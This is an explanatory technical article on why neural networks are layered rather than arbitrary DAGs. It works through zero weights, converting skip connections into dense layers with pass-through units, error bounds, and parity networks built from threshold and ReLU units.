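# Dense neural networks with zeroed weights, sparse network graphs, and how regularisation recovers simple structure

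## What do dense, sparse, layered and acyclic mean for a neural network?

A feedforward neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing elements, called units, which pass numbers along one-way connections. The input units receive numbers, each later unit combines the numbers it receives into one new number, and the output units give the result. No connection leads back to an earlier unit, so the network is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. In the textbook case, the units are arranged in layers and the network is dense, meaning that every unit in one layer sends its output to every unit in the next. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. If most of the weights are zero, the network is sparse.

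In July 2023, a reader of the rationality and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong asked in an open thread why neural nets are organised in layers rather than as a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The reader had two guesses. One was that a few numbers, the sizes of the layers, fix all the connections in a layered network, whereas it is unclear how anyone would find a useful graph in the much larger space of all DAGs. The other was that layers turn the arithmetic into operations on large arrays, which hardware does quickly. The first reply agreed with the hardware guess. Another suggested searching for "sparse neural networks", but the reader objected that every sparse network in that literature was still layered, with most of its weights at zero.

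A neural network's graph has one node for each unit and an arrow from A to B whenever B's output depends directly on A's. The graph is layered if every node A can have an integer label L(A) such that L(B) = L(A) + 1 for every arrow from A to B. A layer is the set of nodes that share a label. For example, a graph with three nodes and arrows from A to B, from A to C and from B to C is not layered, because the path through B requires L(C) = L(A) + 2 while the direct arrow requires L(C) = L(A) + 1. Putting B and C in the same layer leaves an arrow inside that layer, and putting C one layer above B makes the arrow from A to C jump over B's layer. An arrow that jumps over a layer is called a skip connection.

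*Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) defines "layered" in almost the same way. It puts each input at level 0 and every other node one level above the highest node that feeds it. A network is layered if every edge goes up exactly one level. The forum definition is slightly looser because it also allows inputs at higher layers. The two definitions agree when all the inputs are in the lowest layer.

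### A network small enough to compute by hand

A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, then adds up the products and its own constant, the bias. It applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total and sends on the result. For a unit j that receives the numbers yᵢ, the total is xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢyᵢ + bⱼ and the output is f(xⱼ). The bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input whose value is always 1 (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*). The activation function must be nonlinear, because otherwise any stack of units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

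A year earlier Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, had drawn a very small network for the exclusive-or problem. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Inputs wired straight to an output unit cannot manage this, so the network has one hidden unit, meaning a unit that is neither input nor output. Both inputs feed the hidden unit with weight +1 and also feed the output unit with weight +1. The hidden unit feeds the output unit with weight −2. The original units switched on when their total passed a threshold, but the same five weights work with ReLU if the hidden unit has a bias of −1 and the output unit simply passes on its total:

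h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h.

| x₁ | x₂ | Total at hidden unit | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden unit stays at zero until both inputs are on, and then its weight of −2 to the output cancels the inputs' two direct contributions. This network is not layered by the forum reader's definition, because it contains all three arrows of the impossible triangle, with either input as A, the hidden unit as B and the output as C. It is still dense, since all five possible forward connections exist, so being layered and being dense are separate properties.

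The meaning of "layered" has shifted. The layered networks of Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986 had no connections within a layer or from a higher layer to a lower one, but connections could skip layers. That definition fits almost any acyclic network, because the units of a DAG can always be sorted into levels so that every edge points upwards. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) still uses the loose sense, grouping the units of an arbitrary DAG into layers by their distance from the inputs. Only the strict sense, where every edge runs from one layer to the next, distinguishes layered networks from other acyclic ones.

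Many modern deep networks are not strictly layered. The diagrams in *A Shallow Perspective on Deep Neural Nets* show a direct path around every block of layers, so a signal can cross a network of any depth while passing through only one block. The forum reader called graphs in which most edges obey the rule "approximately layered". The term fits these networks well enough, because two dense layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, and a bypass that copies each value forward adds only 1,000 edges.

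"Organised as a DAG" is ambiguous too. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), each node of the graph is a whole layer and each edge represents data flowing between layers. Ordinary feedforward networks are already DAGs in this sense, as one of the forum replies more or less said. The reader was asking about the finer graph, with a node for every unit. Theorists use this graph too. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines a network as a DAG with a weight on each edge and a bias on each node, and treats the layered form as a special case. Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues tried DAGs of neurons in practice in *Breaking the Structure of Multilayer Perceptrons with Complex Topologies* (2023), the same year as the forum question. They noted that earlier work on how topology (which units connect to which) affects performance had given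 inconsistent results.

### What a zero weight does

The weights between two adjacent layers form a table called the weight matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a whole network as a repeated sequence of multiplying by a matrix, adding the biases and applying the activation function to every entry, with no activation after the last layer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an architecture as an activation function plus a list of layer sizes, and those sizes are the forum reader's handful of numbers.

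Suppose three units feed two others, and the weight matrix has rows (2, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 3). If the three sending units output 1, 7 and 4, the receiving units get 2·1 + 0·7 − 1·4 = −2 and 3·4 = 12, before biases. Removing the edges with zero weight doesn't change the outputs for any input, because a term 0·y adds nothing to a sum. Vlačić and Bölcskei therefore treat a zero weight as a missing edge. The middle column is all zeros, so the middle unit has no effect on the next layer, and they leave such units out of their networks.

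The two behave differently during training. The 1986 paper measures error as half the squared difference between actual and desired output, summed over all the examples. Gradient descent calculates how fast the error changes as each weight increases, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step.

If, in the exclusive-or network, we set the weight v from the hidden unit to the output to zero and change nothing else, three of the four cases still come out right. For inputs (1, 1), the output is 2 instead of 0, so the error is ½·2² = 2. The derivative with respect to v is the output's error times the hidden unit's output, 2·1 = 2, so with ε = 0.5 one step of gradient descent moves v from 0 to −1, and the output drops to 1. The next two steps move v to −1.5 and then −1.75, and it converges to −2. (In real training,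 all the weights would change at once.) Gradient descent can restore this connection because a zero weight can still have a nonzero derivative, whereas a missing edge has no weight to adjust.

Pruning sets weights to zero permanently. The zeros have to be held in place, usually with a mask, a pattern of zeros and ones that records which weights to keep. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights and leaves a sparse matrix, from structured pruning, which removes whole units or other large pieces.

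### Three meanings of "dense"

Much of the confusion about dense networks arises because "dense" has several meanings. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2026) considers several definitions before choosing one. In one definition, dense describes storage, meaning that the full table of weights exists, whatever their values. A dense architecture in this sense is a layered network with a trainable weight for every pair of units in adjacent layers, and any of those weights may be zero. Sparse networks are then a special case of dense ones. Rauchwerger and colleagues could not use this definition because they wanted to study networks that cannot be sparse, but it is the right one for asking whether a dense network with zeroed weights loses anything.

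Dense can also mean that most of the weights are nonzero. Graph theorists call a growing sequence of graphs dense if the number of edges stays above some fixed fraction of n², where n is the number of nodes. That definition doesn't apply to a single network, so we can only report its nonzero count, also written L0, or the fraction of its weights that are nonzero. The two-by-three matrix above belongs to a dense architecture, but only 3 of its 6 weights are nonzero.

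However, counting nonzero weights ignores their size. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, one weight of 1,000, and 999 weights of 0.001. All the weights are nonzero, but the 999 small connections together contribute less than 1, while the large one can contribute up to 1,000. For most purposes, this unit has a single input. Rauchwerger and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a strongly dense network, which divides each unit's weighted sum by a number that grows with the network and keeps every weight within a fixed bound B. If the divisor is 1,000 and B is 10, one connection can shift a total by at most a hundredth of the sending unit's output, so a sizeable total needs contributions from many units. The claim in their title applies only to these networks, not to every dense architecture.

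### Spare weights and penalties

A network is overparameterised when it has more trainable weights than it needs to fit the training data. Even the exclusive-or network, with five weights and two biases for four cases, can fit its data with different weights and biases. Changing its hidden unit to ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) leaves all four outputs correct. But at x₁ = x₂ = 0.6, which is not a training case, the original network outputs 0.8 and the altered one outputs 1.2.

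Regularisation is anything added to training that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. One common form is a penalty on the squares of the weights. The two versions differ only in the hidden unit, where the squared weights going in and out sum to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 in the original and 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 in the altered version, so the penalty favours the original. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, has much the same effect. It is about as old as the training method. In a 1986 experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues cut every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that after long training the size of a weight reflected how much it helped reduce the error.

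### What "losing capacity" could mean

Someone who suspects that layers cost a network modelling capacity may have any of three things in mind: what the network can represent, what training finds, or how many examples it takes. Jiao and colleagues attach a quantity to each. On average, a trained network's excess error on new data, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most

approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

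Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divide the theory along the same lines.

Approximation error is the gap between the best network of a given design and the best possible predictor, so it measures expressivity, the set of functions the design can represent. Adding weights cannot increase this error, because setting them to zero gives back the smaller network. The last reply in the LessWrong thread extends this idea, suggesting that if every layer can read the outputs of all earlier layers and weights can be zero, the result should be a fully general DAG. In a strictly layered network, each layer reads only the one before it, so the network needs additional units to carry values forward.

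Optimisation error is the gap between the training error a network reaches and the lowest its design allows. Spare connections may reduce it. Rumelhart and colleagues encountered poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. At a poor local minimum, every small change to the weights makes the error worse, although much better settings exist elsewhere. The function the network learns matters too. Both exclusive-or networks have zero training error but are different functions, so Zhao also asks which solution the algorithm tends to select when many fit.

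Statistical error comes from having finitely many training examples. It is the largest gap between error on those examples and error on new data, taken over all the networks a design allows. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to make the final error acceptably small. Adding slots can increase statistical error, because the largest gap over a bigger set of networks is never smaller and may well be larger. The size of the increase does not depend only on the number of slots. Jiao and colleagues also review bounds for networks whose weights are limited in size, and these guarantees can remain meaningful even when a network has more weights than there are examples.

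## How can any acyclic network be rewritten as dense layers?

Edges in a strictly layered network can only join neighbouring layers. An edge that skips layers therefore becomes a chain of pass-through units, one in each skipped layer, that only copy the value to the next layer. Programs that draw directed graphs in rows similarly replace each long edge with a chain of dummy nodes, so that every line joins neighbouring rows.

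### The construction

Starting from any network whose units form a DAG, the rewriting takes four steps.

1. Label each unit with its level as Vlačić and Bölcskei define it: 0 for an input, and L(v) = 1 + max L(u) for any other unit v, where u ranges over the units that feed v. The label equals the number of edges on the longest path from an input to that unit.
2. Put all the units that share a label in the same layer.
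3. For each unit u, find the highest layer that contains a unit fed by u. Add one pass-through unit for u in every layer strictly between the two. If u is an output of the network but lies below the top layer, continue its copies to the top.
4. Fill in the weight matrices. The weight of an original edge from u to v goes in v's row, in the column that belongs to u or to u's copy in the layer just below v. A pass-through unit gets weight 1 on the unit it copies and a bias of 0. Every other entry is zero.

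Step 1 always finishes because the graph has no loops. A hidden unit with no inputs has a constant output, so its contribution can be added to the biases of the units it feeds. Stier and Granitzer (2019), in *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks*, used the same recursive labels to turn 10,000 random graphs, with 50 to 500 nodes each, into networks for classifying handwritten digits. They kept the edges that skip layers, so they didn't need steps 3 and 4.

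*4Ward* (Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues, 2022) includes a network of nine units. Units 1, 2 and 3 are inputs, units 4, 5 and 6 are in the middle, and units 7, 8 and 9 are outputs. Two of the ten edges skip the middle layer, one from 2 to 7 and one from 3 to 8. The construction adds copies of units 2 and 3 to the middle layer, which grows from three units to five. The two weight matrices then have 5 × 3 and 3 × 5 entries, 30 in all. Twelve are nonzero, namely the ten original weights and a 1 for each copy.

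All the edges that leave a unit share one chain of copies, so the number of pass-through units depends on how many layers each unit's output has to cross, not on how many units use it.

Longest-path labels give the smallest possible number of layers. A path with k edges needs at least k + 1 layers, since every edge must go to a higher layer, and these labels use no more layers than the longest path requires. But they don't always give the fewest copies. Suppose 50 units all take the same single input and all feed one unit in layer 10. With these labels, the 50 units are in layer 1, so their outputs need 50 chains of eight copies, or 400 pass-through units. If we moved the 50 units up to layer 9, we would need only one chain of eight copies of the input. A similar choice arises in graph drawing, where some programs use linear programming to minimise total edge length.

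### Why the output stays the same

For a fixed input, let y_u be the output of unit u in the original network. We prove by induction on l that in layer l, every original unit u and every copy of a lower unit u outputs y_u.

The claim holds for layer 0, which contains only the inputs. Now suppose it holds for layer l − 1, and take an original unit v in layer l. Every unit u that feeds v has a lower label than v, so layer l − 1 contains either u or a copy of u, which outputs y_u. Row v of the weight matrix has the original weight w_vu in that column and zeros in the columns of units that do not feed v. The total at v is therefore Σ w_vu y_u + b_v, as in the original network, and the same activation function turns it into y_v. A copy of u in layer l has weight 1 on a unit that outputs y_u and weight 0 on everything else, so it also outputs y_u, provided that its activation function does not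 change the value. The claim therefore holds for layer l and, by induction, for every layer up to the outputs.

The original units can have any activation functions, even a different one each. The only thing that can go wrong is the copying.

### What it takes to copy a number

If pass-through units may use the identity function, f(x) = x, one unit can copy any number exactly. Gribonval, Kutyniok and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Spaces of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network generalized if its hidden units may each use either the identity or the ordinary activation function, and strict if they all use the ordinary one. Each layer added to lengthen a generalized network with d inputs and k outputs needs only min(d, k) units and the same number of weights, because it can copy either the inputs or the outputs, whichever are fewer.

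In a strict network the ordinary activation function has to do the copying. One ReLU unit copies any non-negative value, including the output of every other ReLU unit. A value that may have either sign, such as a raw input, takes two units:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = −3, the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 3, and their difference is −3. The unit that finally uses x applies its original weight w to the first output and −w to the second. If x is known to be at least −c for some number c, a single unit is enough, because ReLU(x + c) equals x + c and the receiving unit can subtract the extra wc through its bias.

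Gribonval and colleagues prove a general bound for activation functions that can reproduce the identity exactly as a weighted sum of n units plus a constant. Making a generalized network strict then requires at most n times as many units and n² times as many weights. For ReLU, n is 2, so the network needs at most twice the units and four times the weights. The factor of n² arises when a weight connects two copying units, because each unit becomes n units and the single weight becomes n × n weights. A long chain of ReLU copies can avoid this fourfold increase. The two halves of x, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), are non-negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Each half can be copied along its own chain with one weight per layer, and the second subtracted from the first at the end.

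Threshold units output only 0 or 1, so they can copy only binary values. In the exclusive-or network of Rumelhart and colleagues, the hidden unit switches on above 1.5 and the output unit above 0.5. Two more units with thresholds of 0.5 would copy the inputs into the hidden layer correctly, because the inputs are always 0 or 1, but they would turn an input of 0.3 into 0. This problem affects only real-valued inputs that skip a layer, because the outputs of threshold units are already binary.

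A smooth activation function such as tanh bends everywhere except at isolated points, and a single unit can copy a range of values only approximately. The method is to use a stretch of the curve so short that it is almost straight. If f has slope a ≠ 0 at a point x₀, then for small s

x ≈ (f(x₀ + sx) − f(x₀)) / (sa).

With tanh, x₀ = 0 and s = 0.01, an input of 1 gives 0.99997 and an input of 10 gives 9.967. Gribonval and colleagues use one unit for each of the two terms in the numerator, although a bias could supply the second term, which is constant. They show that for any m, a small enough s keeps the error below 1/√m for all x between −√m and √m. With m = 10,000, for example, the error is at most 0.01 for values between −100 and 100. The weights become extreme because the signal must be multiplied by s on the way in and by 1/(sa) on the way out. Approximate copies are still accurate enough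 to prove their theorem that skip connections of this kind leave the approximation classes of such networks unchanged on bounded inputs.

### Exclusive-or in three versions

In the exclusive-or network with skip connections, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h, so both inputs skip the hidden layer. On binary inputs one ReLU unit can copy each of them, so the layered version has three hidden units:

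c₁ = ReLU(x₁), c₂ = ReLU(x₂), h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = c₁ + c₂ − 2h.

The first weight matrix has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the second has the single row (1, 1, −2). Together they have nine entries, two of which are zero because c₁ must not depend on x₂ and c₂ must not depend on x₁.

However, the output unit has no use for the two inputs separately. It needs only their sum, and one hidden unit can carry that:

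s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = s − 2h.

For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), s is 0, 1, 1 and 2 and h is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so y is 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. This network has two hidden units and six weights, none of them zero. The two zeros in the earlier version come from copying a particular graph unit by unit, and the exclusive-or function does not require them. Someone who found the six-weight network after training could not tell from its weights that a sparse graph for the same function exists.

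All three networks give the same output when both inputs are non-negative, but not when either is negative. For the inputs −1 and 3, the skip version and the six-weight version output 0, while the version with separate copies outputs 1, because c₁ turns −1 into 0. For −1 and 0, the skip version outputs −1 and the other two output 0. Adding a third hidden unit, r = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and setting y = s − r − 2h makes the six-weight version match the skip version for all real inputs. It then has nine weights, all non-zero.

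### A case where copying is expensive

Suppose a network has 100 ReLU units in a row, each feeding all the later ones, and all 100 are outputs. There are 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 edges among them. The longest path to each unit runs through all the units before it, so each original unit goes in a different layer. Layer k contains unit k and copies of the k − 1 units before it.

The layered network therefore has 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units, of which 4,950 are copies. Between layers k and k + 1 there are k(k + 1) weight slots. Of these, k hold the original weights into unit k + 1 and another k hold the 1s that copy the units of layer k. Summing from k = 1 to 99 gives 99 · 100 · 101 / 3 = 333,300 slots and 2 · (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 9,900 nonzero weights, so 97% of the slots are zero.

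If only the last unit is an output, the top layer needs no copies and the totals fall slightly, to 4,951 units and 323,499 slots, of which 9,801 are nonzero. Either way, the number of slots grows with the cube of the number of units, while the number of edges grows with the square.

How much the rewriting enlarges the network depends on which weights are counted. Gribonval and colleagues mainly count nonzero weights, because their number is closely related to the storage and arithmetic the network needs. By that measure, the rewriting doubles the network from 4,950 weights to 9,900. But a computer that stores and multiplies the full matrices handles 333,300 weights, about 67 times the original number.

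A network that is already nearly layered grows far less when converted. For example, ten dense layers of 1,000 units each have nine million weight slots between them. Adding one edge from the first layer to the last requires eight pass-through units, one in each of the layers between. Those layers grow to 1,001 units, which adds 16,007 slots, or less than 0.2%. The 100-unit network grows so much because it has a very long path and every unit on it feeds every later one.

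### Joining the outputs of all earlier layers

No copies are necessary if every layer takes input from all the earlier ones, as the last reply in the LessWrong thread *Why are neural nets organised in layers, rather than as a DAG?* suggested. DenseNet is an architecture of this kind. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* describes it as a fully connected network in which each unit after the inputs depends on all units in all previous layers. *Convergence of backpropagation with momentum for network architectures with skip connections* (2017) treats it as the fully general case of a DAG architecture. We can obtain any particular DAG by labelling the units by longest path, as before, and setting the weight to zero wherever the graph has no edge.

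The software library in *4Ward*, by Boccato and colleagues, does this for arbitrary graphs. For each layer, it joins the outputs that the layer uses into one list and multiplies that list by one weight matrix. In the nine-unit example, the first matrix has 3 × 3 entries. The second has 3 × 5, because the output units use units 2 to 6 but not unit 1. Together the matrices have 24 entries, of which ten are nonzero, compared with 30 entries and 12 nonzero weights when the two skipping values go through copies.

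A mask holds the zeros in place during training. The computer multiplies each stored weight by its mask entry, so by the chain rule the derivative of the error with respect to that weight includes the same factor. Where the mask is 0, the derivative is 0, so gradient descent doesn't change the stored weight.

An equivalent method keeps a separate matrix for each pair of layers and adds up the results. If a^(j) is the list of outputs of layer j and W^(j,l) holds the weights from layer j to layer l, then, leaving out biases,

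a^(l) = f(W^(0,l)a^(0) + W^(1,l)a^(1) + … + W^(l−1,l)a^(l−1)).

The totals are the same because multiplying the joined list by one wide matrix computes the same sum in one step. This version can skip any pair of layers with no edges between them, but in the worst case the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of units. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also gives a procedure that turns any DAG into an untrained network that allows edges across layers.

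When each of the 100 units in a row takes the joined outputs of all earlier units as its input, the network has 4,950 weight slots, one per edge, and no zeros. The units must still run one after another, because each depends on the one before. Like the exclusive-or network with skip connections, this network is dense but not layered. The layered version needs 333,300 slots because it allows connections only between neighbouring layers.

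### Weights that are almost zero

Without a mask, training may leave the unwanted weights close to zero rather than exactly zero. To see how much error they can cause, we can compare the exact layered network with one that differs only in its unwanted slots, where each weight can take any value between −ε and ε. We assume that the activation function f never increases the distance between two numbers, so |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ |a − b|. ReLU and tanh satisfy this.

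Over the inputs of interest, let M be the largest absolute value that any unit takes in the exact network, inputs included. Let S be the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any unit of the exact network, and let z be the largest number of unwanted slots at any unit. Let e_l be the largest difference between the two networks at any unit of layer l. Both networks have the same inputs, so e₀ = 0.

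The total at a unit in layer l can go wrong in two ways. Its intended weights multiply values that may already be off by e_(l−1), which contributes at most S·e_(l−1). Its unwanted weights multiply up to z values, each no larger than M + e_(l−1), which contributes at most zε(M + e_(l−1)). Adding the two gives

e_l ≤ (S + zε)·e_(l−1) + zεM.

Applying this inequality once for each of T weight matrices gives a bound on the error at the output:

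e_T ≤ zεM(1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1)), where K = S + zε.

The bound goes to zero with ε, so the output is nearly right when the weights meant to be zero are close enough to it. Gribonval and colleagues prove a qualitative version, in which the whole network converges to its intended form on bounded inputs if each layer does. The same recursion applies when smooth units copy values inexactly, with a new copying error at each layer replacing the term zεM.

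In the layered exclusive-or network, c₁ and c₂ have one unwanted slot each, so on binary inputs the error in the hidden layer is at most ε. The output unit has no unwanted slots, and its weights 1, 1 and −2 sum to 4 in absolute value, so the output error is at most 4ε. The largest actual error is 2ε, when both inputs are 1. The bound is twice that because it allows for an error in h, which has no unwanted slots either.

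Depth and width make the condition much stricter. In the layered version of the 100 units with all 100 outputs, a copy in the top layer has 98 unwanted slots, and there are 99 weight matrices. If M = 1 and S = 1, the bound simplifies to (1 + 98ε)⁹⁹ − 1, so ε must be at most about one millionth to guarantee an error below 0.01.

At ε = 0.01 the bound is extremely large, and the error can be too. If every unwanted weight is +0.01 and the first unit outputs 1, copying values up from a layer of k units multiplies their sum by 1 + 0.01(k − 1). Over 99 steps these factors multiply to about 2 × 10¹⁶, so the outputs of the top layer add up to at least that much, although no output in the exact network exceeds 1. Unwanted weights of mixed sign would partly cancel, so the error would usually be far smaller.

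The inequality also applies to pruning. Setting every weight smaller than ε to zero changes no output by more than the bound, because the pruned network takes the place of the exact one in the inequality. A cut-off that is harmless in a shallow network can therefore ruin a deep one, even when the weights it removes are the same size.

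## Does the choice of graph change what a network can compute?

The choice of graph does not change what a network can compute if there is no limit on the network's size. The layered copy of a graph computes the same function as the original, so a dense architecture with enough layers and enough units per layer can compute every function the graph can. For example, in a graph with 10 inputs and 100 further units, no path passes through more than 100 of those units, and no layer of the copy has to hold more than the 10 inputs and the 100 units, or copies of them. A dense network with 100 layers of 110 units, and about 1.2 million weights, can therefore compute the function of any such graph, provided that each unit may use either the ordinary activation function or the identity. The argument depends on weights being allowed to be zero or close to it, so it does not cover the strongly dense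 networks of Rauchwerger and colleagues.

Real networks have a limited size, so the effect of the graph on what they can compute depends on whether the limit applies to units, nonzero weights, weight slots or layers. The same graph can be the smallest by one of these measures and among the largest by another.

### When layering costs only a constant factor

Gribonval and colleagues compare network designs by how fast their errors shrink as the number of weights grows. Let E(n) be the error of the best network with at most n nonzero weights. The approximation class for a rate α contains, roughly, the functions for which E(n) falls at least as fast as n^(−α). Multiplying the number of weights by a constant doesn't change which functions belong to the class. If one design needs four times as many weights as another, an error of 1/n becomes 4/n, which still falls at the same rate.

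Their theorem is that strict networks have the same approximation classes as generalized ones, which may also use identity units. This holds whether n counts weights or units, and either of two conditions is enough:

- The inputs come from a bounded region, and the activation function is continuous and has a nonzero slope at some point.
- A weighted sum of a few activation units, plus a constant, reproduces the identity exactly. The inputs may then be unbounded.

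ReLU meets both conditions and tanh meets the first.

Generalized networks are still layered, with identity units in place of skip connections. A network on an arbitrary graph can also be converted to this form. Suppose the graph has one output, n edges and a longest path of L edges. At most n units feed into others, and each needs at most L − 1 identity units to copy its value to later layers. Each copy adds one nonzero weight, so the layered network has at most n + (L − 1)n = Ln nonzero weights. For any fixed depth, this is again a constant factor. ReLU networks on arbitrary graphs of that depth therefore achieve no better rate, per nonzero weight, than layered networks whose zeros can go anywhere.

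The theorem is about the best achievable error, not how hard a network is to train. Gribonval and colleagues say that residual networks, whose skip connections make training easier in practice, need separate study.

Threshold units meet neither condition. Their output jumps at one point and is flat everywhere else, and sums of them make staircases, never a straight line. They are a good place to look for cases where the choice of graph changes what a network can compute.

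### Seven-bit parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are on, so exclusive-or is the two-bit case. Take seven bits, let s be their sum, and write [A] for a threshold unit that outputs 1 when condition A holds and 0 otherwise. Three units are enough:

y₁ = [s ≥ 4], y₂ = [s − 4y₁ ≥ 2], y₃ = [s − 4y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ 1].

These units compute the binary digits of s, the last of which is the parity. If s = 6, y₁ = 1 leaves 2, y₂ = 1 leaves 0, and y₃ = 0. This arrangement, where each unit receives all the inputs and the outputs of all earlier units, is called a cascade. In *N-bit parity neural networks with minimum number of threshold neurons*, Arslanov (2016) proved that the minimum for N-bit parity is log₂(N + 1) threshold units, which is three for seven bits.

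The usual solution with one hidden layer and no skip connections takes eight units. Its seven hidden units are [s ≥ 1], [s ≥ 2] and so on up to [s ≥ 7], and the output unit adds their outputs with alternating signs. Fung and Li (2001), in *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates*, proved that n hidden units are necessary for n inputs, but their proof covers only n up to 4, so it does not establish that eight units is the minimum for this design. If the inputs also feed the output unit, three hidden units are enough: [s ≥ 2], [s ≥ 4] and [s ≥ 6]. The output unit subtracts twice their sum from s and checks whether 1 is left.

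In *Solving parity-N problems with feedforward neural networks*, Wilamowski, Hunter and Malinowski (2003) count the hidden units needed to compute the parity of N bits: N in a network with one hidden layer, N/2 if connections may skip that layer, and between log₂(N + 1) − 1 and log₂(N + 1) in a cascade. Kolbusz, Różycki and Bartczak (2018) point out in *The Study of the Influence of Architecture on Effectiveness of Deep Neural Networks Training* that, with ten units in total, a network with a single hidden layer handles 9 bits and a cascade handles 1,023.

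Making the seven-bit cascade strictly layered increases it from three units to 18, because all seven inputs need copies in two layers and y₁ needs one copy. *Neural Nets with VC-Dimension* treats layering as no serious restriction, because "dummy" units can replace edges that skip layers. Here the layered version needs five dummies for every working unit, which makes it much larger than the usual eight-unit network.

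No strictly layered network of threshold units can match the cascade, however many layers it has. Flipping any one input bit changes the parity. The later layers receive only the first layer's outputs, so each flip must change the output of at least one first-layer unit. There are 7 · 2⁶ = 448 pairs of seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit.

To find how many pairs one unit can separate, we can assume that none of its weights is negative, because swapping 0 and 1 for an input reverses the sign of its weight. As the bits turn on one at a time, the unit then switches at most once. The bits can turn on in 7! = 5,040 orders, and any given pair of neighbours occurs in at least 3! · 3! = 36 of them, so one unit separates at most 5,040/36 = 140 pairs. Since 448/140 = 3.2, the first layer needs at least four units, and the network needs at least five including the output unit. For 1,023 bits, the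 same count gives at least 41 units in the first layer, compared with ten in the whole cascade.

ReLU units avoid this problem because one of them can carry the whole sum. Fold the number line at 4 by setting

u = s − 2·ReLU(s − 4).

This leaves the numbers 0 to 4 unchanged and turns 5, 6 and 7 into 3, 2 and 1. It preserves parity, because 8 − s is odd exactly when s is odd. A second fold, v = u − 2·ReLU(u − 2), gives a number from 0 to 2. A third, v − 2·ReLU(v − 1), gives 0 or 1, which is the parity of s. The exclusive-or network with skip connections consists of this last fold alone.

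In a strictly layered network, each fold takes two hidden units, one to pass the number forward and one to add the bend. With skip connections, each fold takes only one, because later units can also receive the inputs directly. The counts in the table include hidden and output units but not biases.

| Network for seven-bit parity | Units | Nonzero weights | Weight slots | Edges on longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
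| Threshold cascade | 3 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Threshold, one hidden layer, inputs also feed the output | 4 | 31 | 31 | 2 |
| Threshold, one hidden layer, strictly layered | 8 | 56 | 56 | 2 |
| Threshold cascade with copies | 18 | 39 | 137 | 3 |
| ReLU folds with skip connections | 4 | 34 | 34 | 4 |
| ReLU folds, strictly layered | 7 | 24 | 24 | 4 |

Skip connections reduce the number of units in both families. But the layered ReLU network has fewer weights than its skip version, because every unit that receives the inputs again through skip connections needs seven weights for them. For 1,023 bits, the layered ReLU network uses 21 units and 2,084 weights, while the threshold cascade uses 10 units and 10,275 weights.

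A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. Kolbusz and colleagues trained networks with and without skip connections on bumpy test surfaces, 100 times each, and counted a run as successful if the error fell below 0.01. On the Rastrigin function of two variables, strictly layered networks with six hidden layers of two units never succeeded, while networks with skip connections always did. With seven units per layer, both succeeded every time. Extra width helped less on the Schwefel function, where networks with eight layers of eight units succeeded in 13% of runs without skip connections and 94% with them. They attribute the failures to vanishing gradients, meaning that the error signal fades as it passes back through many layers. The success rates alone can't rule out that the narrow networks lacked capacity, and the networks with skip connections also had more connections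 overall.

### Depth

Much of the cascade's advantage comes from its depth. Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath show in *Computing with Almost Optimal Size Neural Networks* that networks of depth d + 1 can compute the parity of n bits with about d·n^(1/d) threshold units. Depth here is the length of the longest path from input to output, so the networks may have skip connections. For a million bits, ignoring constant factors, they need a million units at depth 2, 2,000 at depth 3 and 300 at depth 4. A cascade needs only 20 units, but its depth is also 20. Siu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, assuming the weights grow no faster than some power of n.

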